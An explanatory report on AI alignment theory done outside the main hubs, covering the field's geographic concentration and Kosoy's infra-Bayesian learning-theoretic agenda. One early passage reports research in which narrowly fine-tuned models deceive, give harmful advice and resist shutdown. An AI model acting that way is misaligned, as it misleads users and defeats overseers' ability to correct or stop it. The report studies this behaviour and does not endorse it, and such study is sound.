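# Alignment theory done far from the Bay Area and London

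## What is alignment theory, and what does "far from the hubs" mean?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems, including very capable ones, to pursue what their developers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also includes monitoring models that might not be aligned and limiting what they can do. Alignment theory is alignment work that produces definitions, theorems or arguments. Most other alignment work consists of experiments on trained models.

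The San Francisco Bay Area and London dominate the field, and the leading AI companies and most alignment organisations have their offices there. Much of the theory came from elsewhere, including from a mathematician in Haifa, decision theorists in several countries, groups in Canberra, Melbourne and Prague, and several academic philosophers. It is hard to tell whether distance changed what became of their work without first specifying which kind of distance is meant and what would count as success.

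Not everyone uses the word "alignment" this way. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a statistical study of 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences, describes two camps that both want more investment in alignment but define it differently. The safety camp worries about deceptive systems and threats to human survival, while the ethics camp worries about bias and other harms that AI already causes. The theorists in Haifa, Canberra and the other places in this report are almost all in the safety camp.

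### Theory and experiment

Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year, describes a typical experimental line of work. Researchers train a language model further on one narrow antisocial task, then test it on unrelated ones. The model deceives, gives harmful advice and resists shutdown, though nobody trained it to. This work requires a model and the computing power to retrain it.

By contrast, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) proved their results in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* without using a trained model. They showed that for one class of repeated choice problems, some learning method runs fast and does nearly as well as any method could. They also proved that several slightly more general classes are computationally intractable.

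Agent foundations, the most abstract part of alignment theory, is the search for mathematical accounts of agency, reasoning and goals. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, tries to explain why researchers in this field run no experiments. The powerful agents they want to understand don't exist yet, and would be too dangerous to build as a test. Altair thinks present models don't show the phenomenon in question. In this view, the field lacks understanding of facts it already has, and can make progress without experiments, much as the theory of computation could advance a long way before anyone had built a modern computer. Altair spends the working day reading mathematics, pacing about, and trying to state and prove theorems. The nearest thing to an experiment is searching for earlier papers or trying an idea out on another researcher.

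One reader of the post replied that humans are agents of a sort, and so to some degree are current models, which are easy to test. The reader asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency about the first very powerful AI if it has no consequences for humans or current models. The reader also suspected that people remember the few pieces of elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the many that never did. Another commenter answered by citing Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments, and the first reader replied that such ideas lasted because experiments later checked them.

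The critic raises a valid point for judging any of this work. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but not whether those definitions fit any AI system that anyone will build. Judging that requires other evidence, including whether people who build AI systems find the theory useful.

### Agents, policies, priors and regret

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed so far. A learning agent usually starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any evidence. Evidence then raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others.

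Suppose an agent guesses coin tosses and earns a point for each correct guess. It considers two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time, and gives each a prior of one half. If the 90% hypothesis is true, someone who knew this from the start would guess heads every time and average 0.9 points a toss. The agent falls short of that only in the first few tosses, while it has little evidence. Its expected total shortfall is about 0.6 points, however long the game lasts.

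That shortfall is the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with a benchmark agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers, makes the regret so small.

Now suppose the coin is replaced by a machine that strictly alternates heads and tails, starting with heads. Neither hypothesis fits. After the first head, the agent puts 90% on the heads-heavy coin, guesses heads, and gets tails. The tail exactly cancels the evidence from the head, so the agent returns to 50% on each hypothesis and guesses at random. This repeats forever. Every pair of tosses has one random guess and one certain miss, so the agent averages a quarter of a point per toss, half what it would score by ignoring the evidence and always guessing at random. Against a benchmark that knows the pattern, its expected regret is 750 points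 after 1,000 tosses and keeps growing at the same rate.

So theorists look for learners whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average regret per round then shrinks toward zero, which is what they mean by learning. For example, if regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it is about 100 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 a round, and about 1,000 points after a million rounds, or 0.001 a round.

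Realizability is a strong assumption for an AI in the real world, and other agents make it stronger. Kosoy and Pathak illustrate this with two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class, but a strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself fall outside it. If Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false from the start. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem, and Kosoy and Pathak list finding a broad, natural class that contains its own learner as an open problem. More generally, an agent can only hold a complete hypothesis about something simpler than itself, and a world containing other agents at least as powerful as it is not simpler.

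### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a different difficulty when other agents can predict what it will do. The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person can take the closed box alone or take both. Beforehand, a predictor with 99% accuracy forecast the choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone.

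| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. It works out how likely each outcome is, given that it performs the act, and picks the act with the highest average payoff, weighted by those probabilities. If the agent takes only the closed box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this, so the value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If it takes both, the value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes only the closed box, and with these payoffs it would do the same for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

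Under causal decision theory, an agent should count only what its act causes. By the time of the choice, the million is either in the closed box or not, and nothing the agent does can change that. If the probability that it is there is *q*, taking only the closed box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever *q* is. A friend who could see into the closed box would advise taking both whether or not the million was there.

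Evidential theorists favor taking one box because people who do so end up richer. Over many rounds they average $990,000, while people who take both boxes average $11,000. Causal theorists accept these figures but reply that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, whose closed boxes were full before they chose. The two sides disagree about whether a choice should count as evidence about a past it cannot affect.

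The predictor is far-fetched when the chooser is human, but much less so when the chooser is software, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it on the same input and see what it does. Kosoy and Pathak include both situations, agents that run similar code and agents that can predict one another, among the cases where realizability fails.

### How concentrated the field is

Published counts of the field differ by a factor of about a hundred, depending on what they include. The newest count by country is *AI safety*, a page of publication statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) in Washington. It covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and assigns each article to every country where one of its authors works. The United States has 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, followed by China with 12%, Germany with 5%, and the United Kingdom and India with 4% each.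 Australia has 2%, but its articles average 50.9 citations, the most of any country in the top ten. Neither Israel nor the Czech Republic is in the top ten.

These figures, which make the field look rather spread out, cover a great deal besides alignment. Another of the observatory's pages, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias among its research clusters. The shares suggest a total of more than 50,000 articles, of which alignment theory can be only a small fraction. Counting articles also misses the many blog posts that alignment theorists write.

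There is less evidence by city, and it is older. A forum comment from May 2024 or earlier, under the heading *alignment related jobs outside of london sf*, reports a tally of AI safety and policy vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Of 112 roles, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 in London, and 35 elsewhere or remote. The two cities therefore had 69% of the vacancies, while the whole of the United States and United Kingdom had about a quarter of the articles in ETO's much broader count. The tally covers vacancies rather than people, so it misses independent theorists who live on grants.

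Published headcounts also exist, but they sort people by employer. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an estimate by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which searched public profiles and found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figure was too low. Arb Research estimated that, across most of the industry, more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on adjusting models after their initial training.

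*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) gives some idea of why such numbers disagree so much. Its author spent several weeks of spring 2026 counting the field for MATS, a research fellowship, and kept running into the same problems. One funder held senior posts at four organisations. Some groups give only 10% to 25% of their effort to AI. The count also missed contractors, including the author.

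What nobody seems to dispute is the general shape. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a 2026 post, names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as home to most of the talent, though it offers no figures. Newcomers go to the same places: MATS has its fellows work for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London. (Oxford lies outside the Bay Area and London, but an hour's train ride from London is hardly remote, and a theorist there is a poor test of isolation.)

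### Four distances

"Far from the hubs" runs together at least four separate things: distance from AI companies, from peers, from funders and from the strongest models.

A researcher at an AI company can take an idea directly to the people who train models, but the company has some control over what gets published. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before release, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be cleared. A theorist in Canberra or Prague doesn't need that clearance, but also has no colleagues in the same office who train models.

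Peers also matter, perhaps more to theorists than to anyone else, if Altair is right that talking to other researchers is the closest thing the work has to an experiment. Peers vouch for one another too. Altair told Transformer that when choosing people for a new research team, it is much easier to take on an applicant you already know than a stranger you have to vet. But *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* warns that having too much of the field in one place breeds groupthink, and says the differences between the British and Bay Area communities have improved debate. It also concedes that pulling people away from the big centres could do net harm.

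A safety researcher in Beijing can live near AI companies and still have little chance of getting a grant. China has large AI companies and produces 12% of the articles in ETO's broad count, but independent safety work there has almost no money, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*. The rules for charities make it hard to fund independent organisations, even where wealthy donors exist. By contrast, Transformer reports that one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

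Being far from the strongest models has the least to do with where a researcher lives. Many academics feel they must join a company to work on these models, yet some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics do. The European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) refers to an American directive that restricts foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The forum is an association that campaigns for Europe to depend less on foreign AI. As its newsletter describes the directive, the restriction is based on nationality, so it could shut out a foreigner living in San Francisco. For someone who proves theorems with pen and paper, lack of access may have been no disadvantage, at least until models became good enough at mathematics to help.

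CORAL, the group behind a body of work called the learning-theoretic agenda, shows how widely the four can differ. Its lead researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, does much of the mathematics and works at the Technion in Haifa, thousands of miles from either hub. The group is registered in Delaware, and its money comes from London and San Francisco.

### Uptake, direction and quality

Distance could have affected three things about a theory. One is uptake, its use by other people, which has four grades. At the lowest grade, others cite the theory. Above that, they extend it with their own results, or implement it in code or an experiment. At the highest, a company uses it to train models that it deploys. When a theory's own author extends it, that is a sign of progress, not uptake. For example, Kosoy and Pathak extend an earlier paper on the same kind of problem, but Kosoy wrote that paper too.

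Low uptake of theory from far outside the hubs would be weak evidence that distance is the cause. A company that improves its models by trial and measurement may have no use for an abstract theorem, wherever its author lives. The fair comparison is with equally abstract theory from Berkeley or London. If that work is used no more often, the subject is the more likely cause. However, survivorship bias can hide the effect of distance, because distant theorists who gave up before anyone noticed their work are missing from the record.

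Direction means which questions a theorist chooses. It is hard to tell whether location shapes that choice or the choice shapes location. Someone far from any AI company might choose problems that need no models because they have no models to work with, but someone who already preferred such problems would have had less reason to move to a hub. Dates help a little, because a change in a theorist's questions after a move, a new grant or a new collaborator is better evidence of influence than the questions themselves.

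Quality covers correctness, peer review, and awareness of earlier literature. Isolation could plausibly harm all three, but so can working among like-minded colleagues. Language researchers in academia complained to Transformer that newcomers who study the inner workings of models, a specialty strong in the Bay Area, tend to reinvent known methods because they ignore the academic venues. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports 83.1% homophily, the tendency of like to link with like, in the safety and ethics literature. When David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, one common answer, which a theorist working alone in another country could hardly give, was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

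## What has the learning-theoretic agenda, led from Israel, proved?

Vanessa Kosoy first described the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and gave a fuller account in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Its aim is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, whose use Kosoy compares to that of proofs in cryptography. A proof that an AI design is aligned would not make anyone certain, because its assumptions might fail in the real machine, just as a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. But people would then need to worry only about the assumptions, rather than about mistakes hidden in a chain of plausible steps.

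The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Kosoy finds five gaps in it. No computer can run AIXI, and nobody can guarantee that it does well in any particular environment. It can value only what it observes directly, and it judges simplicity by its own observations rather than by the physical laws behind them. The definition also doesn't help identify which real systems are agents or what they want.

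Most of the published theorems concern the second gap, specifically what an agent can be sure of achieving when realizability fails. This part of the agenda is called infra-Bayesianism, and Kosoy complains that people often mistake it for the whole agenda.

### Why realizability fails

Suppose Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way. Alice then simulates Bob simulating Alice, and never finishes. An agent also has trouble modeling itself. David Matolcsi points out in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a post written during a MATS fellowship, that an agent with a complete model of itself could look up what the model predicts and do the opposite. Even AIXI can't model its equals, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable, so its hypotheses exclude any world containing a second AIXI.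 One attempted fix gives every agent access to the same "reflective oracle", but then somebody has to coordinate the agents' designs in advance.

In Matolcsi's example of what can go wrong, an agent chooses each round between a good action and a bad one that always loses it a point. It also sees a stream of 0s and 1s, which its actions don't affect. All its hypotheses treat each symbol as an independent random draw. The agent plays the bad action until the symbols stop alternating perfectly, then plays the good action for ever. If the symbols come from a fair coin, it plays the bad action only three times on average. Its regret is tiny under every hypothesis it considers, but if the symbols never stop alternating, it plays the bad action for ever.

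A larger set of hypotheses still leaves sequences that cause the problem. If the agent considers every environment with finitely many states, it will handle alternation. But the same flaw can occur with a sequence that marks the square-free numbers (those not divisible by any square above 1), because no such environment generates that sequence reliably.

Learning theorists usually respond to unrealizability with "agnostic" guarantees. They assume nothing about the environment and prove only that the learner will do about as well as the best strategy in some fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak note that this often takes too much computation even in simple prediction tasks, and usually too much data in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. Infra-Bayesianism keeps hypotheses about the environment but lets them be incomplete. For example, a hypothesis can describe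 what happens when someone touches a hot stove without describing the weather.

### Credal sets and the worst-case rule

The mathematical object for an incomplete hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every mixture of them, and closed means that the set includes its own boundary. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, shows that these requirements cost nothing, because adding the missing mixtures and boundary points never changes the worst case. The agent then follows this rule:

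best action = the action *a* that maximises the minimum, over all distributions *P* in the credal set, of the expected reward of *a* under *P*.

Suppose a machine has two arms. Arm A wins a point with a probability known only to be between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm B wins a point with probability 0.5. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range values A at the midpoint, 0.65, and picks A. An agent using the worst-case rule values A at 0.4 and B at 0.5, so it picks B, which guarantees an average of 0.5 points a round. If A's probability is actually 0.8, this agent averages 0.3 points a round less than it would have with A.

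People often choose this way. Kosoy cites the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Most people will pay less for a $100 bet on the second urn than on the first, whether the bet is on red or black. A Bayesian who simply maximises expected money values each bet on the first urn at $50 and can't value both bets on the second at less, because those two values must add up to $100. An agent whose credal set puts the chance of red in the second urn between 0.4 and 0.6 values both at $40. People's choices don't show that the rule is a good one. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it a more principled defence in 1989, when they derived it from a short list of axioms about preferences.

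The worst case is a minimum over the credal set only, so an agent that knows arm B wins half the time can rely on that, however pessimistic it is about everything else. This answers the common objection that the worst case is always a catastrophe, since anyone might have a stroke in the next minute.

### Updating beliefs

The worst-case rule has a problem when the agent learns something. For example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $1. If not, the agent is told that it is not yellow and bets on red or black, winning $1 for a correct guess.

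| Ball | Chance | Plan: bet on red | Plan: bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $1 | $0 |
| Black | *b*, from 0 to 2/3 | $0 | $1 |
| Yellow | 2/3 − *b* | $1 | $1 |

Before the draw, betting on black is the better plan. It wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix, while betting on red wins with probability 1/3 if there are no yellow balls.

Now the agent hears "not yellow". The obvious way to update is to delete yellow from each distribution and rescale the rest. The chance of red then lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, a bet on red wins a third of the time and a bet on black never wins, so the agent switches to red, even though its original plan already allowed for this news.

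The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping, for each distribution, the unscaled probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible and an offset, which is the expected reward from the branch that the agent has just ruled out. Here the offset is the chance of yellow times $1, or 2/3 − *b*. Betting on red is now worth 1/3 + (2/3 − *b*) = 1 − *b*, which is 1/3 at worst. Betting on black is worth *b* + (2/3 − *b*) = 2/3, so the agent stays with black. (The full rule also rescales the results, which doesn't affect any choice.) If yellow had paid nothing, the offset would be zero and the agent would bet on red, which would also have been the better plan beforehand.

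So the agent has to remember what it stood to gain in situations that did not arise, while an ordinary Bayesian agent can forget this. The resulting objects are credal sets with offsets attached, which Kosoy calls infradistributions.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the update rule as equivalent to one that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1993, and Kosoy doesn't present it as new. They expressed it as an ordering of functions, while her group used convex sets or, equivalently, concave functionals. The different notation may suggest that the group worked out the rule before finding the economists' version. If so, it lacked a colleague in economics rather than one at an AI company.

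Kosoy names two products of infra-Bayesianism that she could not see how to get from any rival approach to unrealizability: physicalism, a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and a way to handle Newcomb's problem. An ordinary hypothesis about an environment describes how the next observation depends on what has happened so far, so it cannot represent a predictor that has already responded to the agent's future choice. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis does not specify the forecast, and it adds a fictional rule that gives the agent infinite reward if it ever acts against the forecast, so a wrong forecast is never the worst case. An agent that plans to take only the closed box is then sure of $1,000,000, while one that plans to take both is sure of only $1,000, so an agent that maximizes its worst-case reward takes only the closed box.

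### The robust bandit game

The simplest place to study learning with credal sets is the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options that takes its name from slot machines. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis at the start, and each round then has four steps:

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm.
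3. Chance draws an outcome from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner collects a reward, which depends on the arm and the outcome in a way it knows.

The value of an arm is its worst-case expected reward under the true hypothesis. Write *V*\* for the value of the best arm. The regret over *T* rounds is then

*R* = *T* × *V*\* − the learner's expected total reward.

With arms A and B from the earlier example, *V*\* is 0.5. Suppose the adversary lets A win 70% of the time. A learner that plays A for 1,000 rounds expects 700 points against a benchmark of 500, so its regret is −200. A learner that plays B has zero regret, although it expects 200 fewer points than the first learner. For ordinary adversarial bandits, theorists use a stricter benchmark, the best single arm in hindsight. Kosoy's thesis presents the weaker benchmark as a trade-off for weaker assumptions. *Regret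 Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites an earlier theorem that in some robust reinforcement learning problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

The modest benchmark also makes learning possible when the learner may never find out which hypothesis is true. Suppose it doesn't know whether A's range is 0.4 to 0.9 or 0.6 to 0.9. An optimistic learner tries A. As long as A wins at least 60% of the time, the learner has no reason to stop, whichever range is true. If A's winning rate falls to 40%, the evidence eventually rules out the narrower range and the learner moves to B, having lost a tenth of a point a round in the meantime. If the adversary never lets A's rate fall below 60%, the learner never finds out which range was true, but it loses nothing.

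### Four sets of theorems

The first results are in Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, supervised by the learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz. The thesis studies "imprecise bandits", which later papers call "robust bandits". One of its examples is a city that resets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema shifts with the weather, the films, and even the lights themselves. The usual bandit theories need either a fixed distribution of traffic or a reward that varies smoothly with the light settings, while a robust bandit needs only the average number of trips to be steady.

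The learner in the thesis keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence so far. It picks the one with the highest promised reward and plays the best arm under that hypothesis until the average outcome lets it shrink the set substantially, then repeats the process. Kosoy proved that when the hypotheses are linear constraints on the average outcome, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. If the best arm is ahead by a clear gap, regret grows only logarithmically.

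The size of the bound depends on the geometry of the constraints. In the traffic example, a constraint is a flat surface cutting through the space of possible traffic patterns. A small error about the surface's position changes the worst case only slightly if the surface cuts through at a steep angle, but if it barely touches the edge of the space, the same error can change the worst case a lot, and the bound becomes very large. The bound also grows with the square of the number of unknown parameters.

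Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), a leading specialist venue, covers much more than bandits. Its framework includes reinforcement learning in episodes, because a whole strategy for an episode can count as one choice. Appel and Kosoy adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which other theorists had devised to measure how much reward a learner must risk to tell similar models apart. With credal sets, one model can be similar to another without the reverse being true. For example, an arm that always wins half the time fits "between 0.4 and 0.9", but an arm that varies over that whole range doesn't fit "always half".

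Their upper and lower bounds don't meet, but they are close enough to determine which classes of models allow regret to grow like *T* raised to a power below 1. For robust linear bandits, they reduced the bound's dependence on the number of parameters from quadratic to linear, so with ten parameters a factor of 100 becomes 10. For one standard kind of episodic reinforcement learning, they improved the bound's growth from the two-thirds power of the number of episodes to the square root. They also observe that a learner with low regret takes advantage of favorable environments. Several incomplete models can be true of the same environment, and the learner's average reward roughly matches or exceeds the best guarantee any of them offers. They did not provide an algorithm that runs in reasonable time.

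In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) drops rewards and probabilities and studies only prediction. The learner predicts a set of labels, and the prediction is correct if the set contains the label that then appears and no label that the true hypothesis forbids. For example, if a Python file begins with "2=", the only legal next character is "=", so a learner that also lists other characters has made a mistake. After "2==", many characters are legal, and the learner needs to list the one that appears without listing any illegal ones.

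In the classical version of the problem, where each hypothesis gives one correct label, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a paper in the 2026 COLT proceedings, Kosoy proved that ambiguity adds exactly one more possibility, growth like the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

Learning can also be far slower with ambiguous hypotheses. A good learner makes at most nine mistakes with 1,000 classical hypotheses, because each mistake can eliminate half of those that remain, but it may make 999 with 1,000 ambiguous ones. In Kosoy's example, there is a row of positions, one of which always shows 1, while the others can show 0 or 1. If the learner predicts that a position will show only 1 and a 0 appears, it has made a mistake and eliminated just one candidate.

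None of these papers shows that a learner could do the calculations in practice. Kosoy and Pathak studied that question in October 2026 for linear robust bandits, in which arms and outcomes are points in balls, rewards are linear, and linear equations restrict the average outcome. Their learner stores what it has learned as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that grows to include new combinations of arm and average outcome.

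In a first version, the learner plays one arm for a block of *n* rounds, choosing the arm that looks best in the worst case that the ellipsoid allows. If the block's average outcome lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only like log *n*. A block that leads to an enlargement may add as much as *n* to the regret. The other blocks add about √*n* each, or *T*/√*n* in total. The two contributions balance when *n* is about *T*^(2/3). For *T* = 10,000, that means blocks of about 464 rounds and a total regret of the order of 464.

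In the better version, the learner recalculates a bound on the regret the current block may have added after every outcome, rather than waiting for the block to end, and stops as soon as the evidence against its ellipsoid is strong enough. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, which reduces regret to the order of √*T*, or 100 for 10,000 rounds. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they compare growth rates rather than predict scores. Apart from such factors, no learner can do better than √*T*, because theorists had already proved that limit for ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case.

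The learner runs in polynomial time, meaning that its computation grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem. But Kosoy and Pathak also show that small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. Excluding the simplex is an awkward restriction, since it is the natural shape for the probabilities of finitely many outcomes. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or if the constraints are slightly more complicated. In all these cases, even a learner that knew the true hypothesis could not quickly compute the best arm. In another example, computing the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

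The 2023 overview listed next steps after the bandit work, including an extension to reinforcement learning, a better measure of difficulty, and the computational cost of learning. Appel and Kosoy made progress on the first and completed the second, and Kosoy and Pathak settled the third for one special case. That is a respectable record for a small group, but every theorem still assumes that some hypothesis in the learner's class is true, though possibly incomplete. This assumption is much weaker than full realizability. All four papers also use plain sets, with no offsets, so their definitions don't involve the update rule that keeps an infra-Bayesian agent consistent over time. The 2023 list also included studying bandits with the more general infradistributions.

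### How much is a worst-case guarantee worth?

Matolcsi's main criticism is that an agent can have low regret in this sense and still behave in very silly ways. The earlier agent, which plays the bad action while the symbols alternate, is an example if it loses 3 points for seeing a 1 and 1 point for playing the bad action. Under a hypothesis that lets the adversary show anything, the most the adversary can do to a sensible agent is show a 1 every round, for a loss of 3 points a round. To exploit the flawed agent, it would have to alternate the symbols, and the agent would then lose only 2.5 points a round on average, 1.5 from the symbols and 1 from the bad action. The adversary does more damage by showing a 1 every round, so the flawed agent's worst case is about as good as the sensible agent's, and its regret is nearly zero. But in a world where the symbols happen to alternate, the flawed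 agent still needlessly loses a point every round.

Incomplete hypotheses do help in other cases. The sequence that shows a 1 at every square-free position obeys a simple partial rule that positions divisible by 4 or 9 show a 0. If the adversary has to obey only that rule, it can show a 1 in two-thirds of the positions, for 2 points a round. If it follows the square-free sequence exactly, it shows a 1 in about 61% of them, for 1.82 points, and tricks the flawed agent out of another point, for 2.82. The adversary now gets more points by exploiting the flaw, so the flawed agent has high regret, and a guarantee of low regret rules it out. A classical learner that considers only complete finite-state hypotheses has no such protection. Matolcsi counts this as an improvement and calls the direction promising. He considers it an open question whether any set of hypotheses is both detailed enough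 for the real world and small enough to fit inside an agent, and thinks this kind of theorising may not be much use for answering it.

Matolcsi illustrates the same weakness with a story about a hot stove. An agent has learned that the stove burns, and it expects the worst of everything it can't model. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. It is now better off than in its worst case by more than the pain of a burn, so it could touch the stove and still meet its guarantee. Matolcsi considered adding hypotheses that limit how bad unmodelled events are on average, but could not find a workable period to average over. No fixed period works if good and bad spells keep getting longer, and a period tied to the agent's lifespan makes the hypotheses impossible to learn.

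Kosoy replied that an agent touches the stove only to explore, as chemists once did things that looked foolish. Matolcsi answered that this agent has already burned itself many times and should still apply the lesson when the weather changes. Kosoy conceded that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms wouldn't do it, because they follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis and would touch the stove only if that policy involved doing so. She then proposed a stronger requirement that would exclude the behaviour, but withdrew it in her next comment because two incomplete hypotheses can both be true while no single policy is best for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with rich enough hypotheses can never be sure the stove is useless, and may have to keep testing it.

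The two positions are compatible. Matolcsi is right about what the theorems guarantee, and Kosoy may well be right about how sensible algorithms behave, but nobody in the exchange had a theorem connecting the guarantees to that behavior. Kosoy's evidence that enough hypotheses could fit inside an agent was indirect. Deep learning uses simple algorithms and works across many domains, which suggests to her that some rich but manageable set of hypotheses exists.

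### Physicalism and its odd consequence

AIXI's hypotheses describe what it will observe after each action. Physicists, by contrast, judge a theory's simplicity by its equations for particles or fields, and equations for the colours on somebody's retina would be very complicated. Kosoy argues that an agent whose theories centre on its own inputs treats itself as a privileged part of the universe. To avoid this, infra-Bayesian physicalism uses hypotheses about the whole universe, including which computations take place in it. The agent is one of those computations, and its goals can concern any of them, so it can care about people it will never observe. Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism.

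It constrains an agent's values with the monotonicity principle, which Kosoy herself called bizarre. Under this principle, adding computations to the universe can never make it worse by the agent's standards. If a mind in agony is a computation, the agent can be indifferent to it but cannot want it not to exist. This is alarming in a theory meant for aligning AI with people, who want to prevent suffering.

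Matolcsi argues that the principle follows naturally from worst-case reasoning. Suppose an agent wants there to be ice cream and no torture, and cares less about each further copy of either than about the first. It can't inspect the whole universe, so it assumes the worst case, in which the unseen parts are full of torture and contain no ice cream. The agent then achieves almost nothing by preventing torture it can see, but making ice cream is still worthwhile. An agent that gave every copy full weight would avoid this problem, but physicalism relies heavily on the assumption that further copies count for less, so dropping that assumption would mean rebuilding the theory.

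In 2023 Kosoy had only what she called wildly speculative explanations for the principle. She later added a note to the overview saying there is now a "seemingly satisfactory solution".

### Physicalist Superimitation

Physicalist Superimitation is Kosoy's proposal for turning the theory into an aligned AI. Its name has changed too, from PreDCA and more recently to Computational Superimitation. The AI would work out what its user wants and pursue the same goals more capably than the user can. In its simplest form, the proposal has four steps:

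1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find all the agents in it.
2. Find the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using in each one the utility function of its own user.

Finding agents requires a test of agency. Any object maximises at least one utility function, the one that rewards behaving exactly as that object does. Kosoy's measure therefore weighs how well a system pursues a goal against how much information it takes to specify that goal. A rock fully achieves the goal of behaving as it does, but specifying that goal takes as much information as specifying the behaviour, so the rock scores roughly zero.

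To explain how an AI could identify its user, Kosoy imagines it starting up in a room with one person, who reads its output on a terminal while it watches through a camera. The AI can pick out this person because the two influence each other quickly and directly, and it has no such loop with anyone else. It takes its goals only from the user's past, before it began to affect them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

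Kosoy would call the result aligned if the AI approximately maximises the user's expected utility as judged by the user's own beliefs. Using the user's beliefs is meant to stop the AI from adopting a hypothesis that the user would reject, such as that it lives in a simulation run by a hostile agent who must be obeyed. As far as Kosoy could tell, no competing proposal explained how to prevent this kind of failure reliably.

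Nobody has proved that Physicalist Superimitation meets this standard, and Kosoy described it in 2023 as informal. The four steps specify what the AI should optimise but include no algorithm for doing so. The measure of agency uses the same uncomputable notion of simplicity as AIXI. Step 3 also needs some assurance that behaviour reveals goals. Kosoy conjectured that if two utility functions make the same policy ideal, they must agree in a certain local sense. The conjecture is false as stated, though she thinks other versions might hold.

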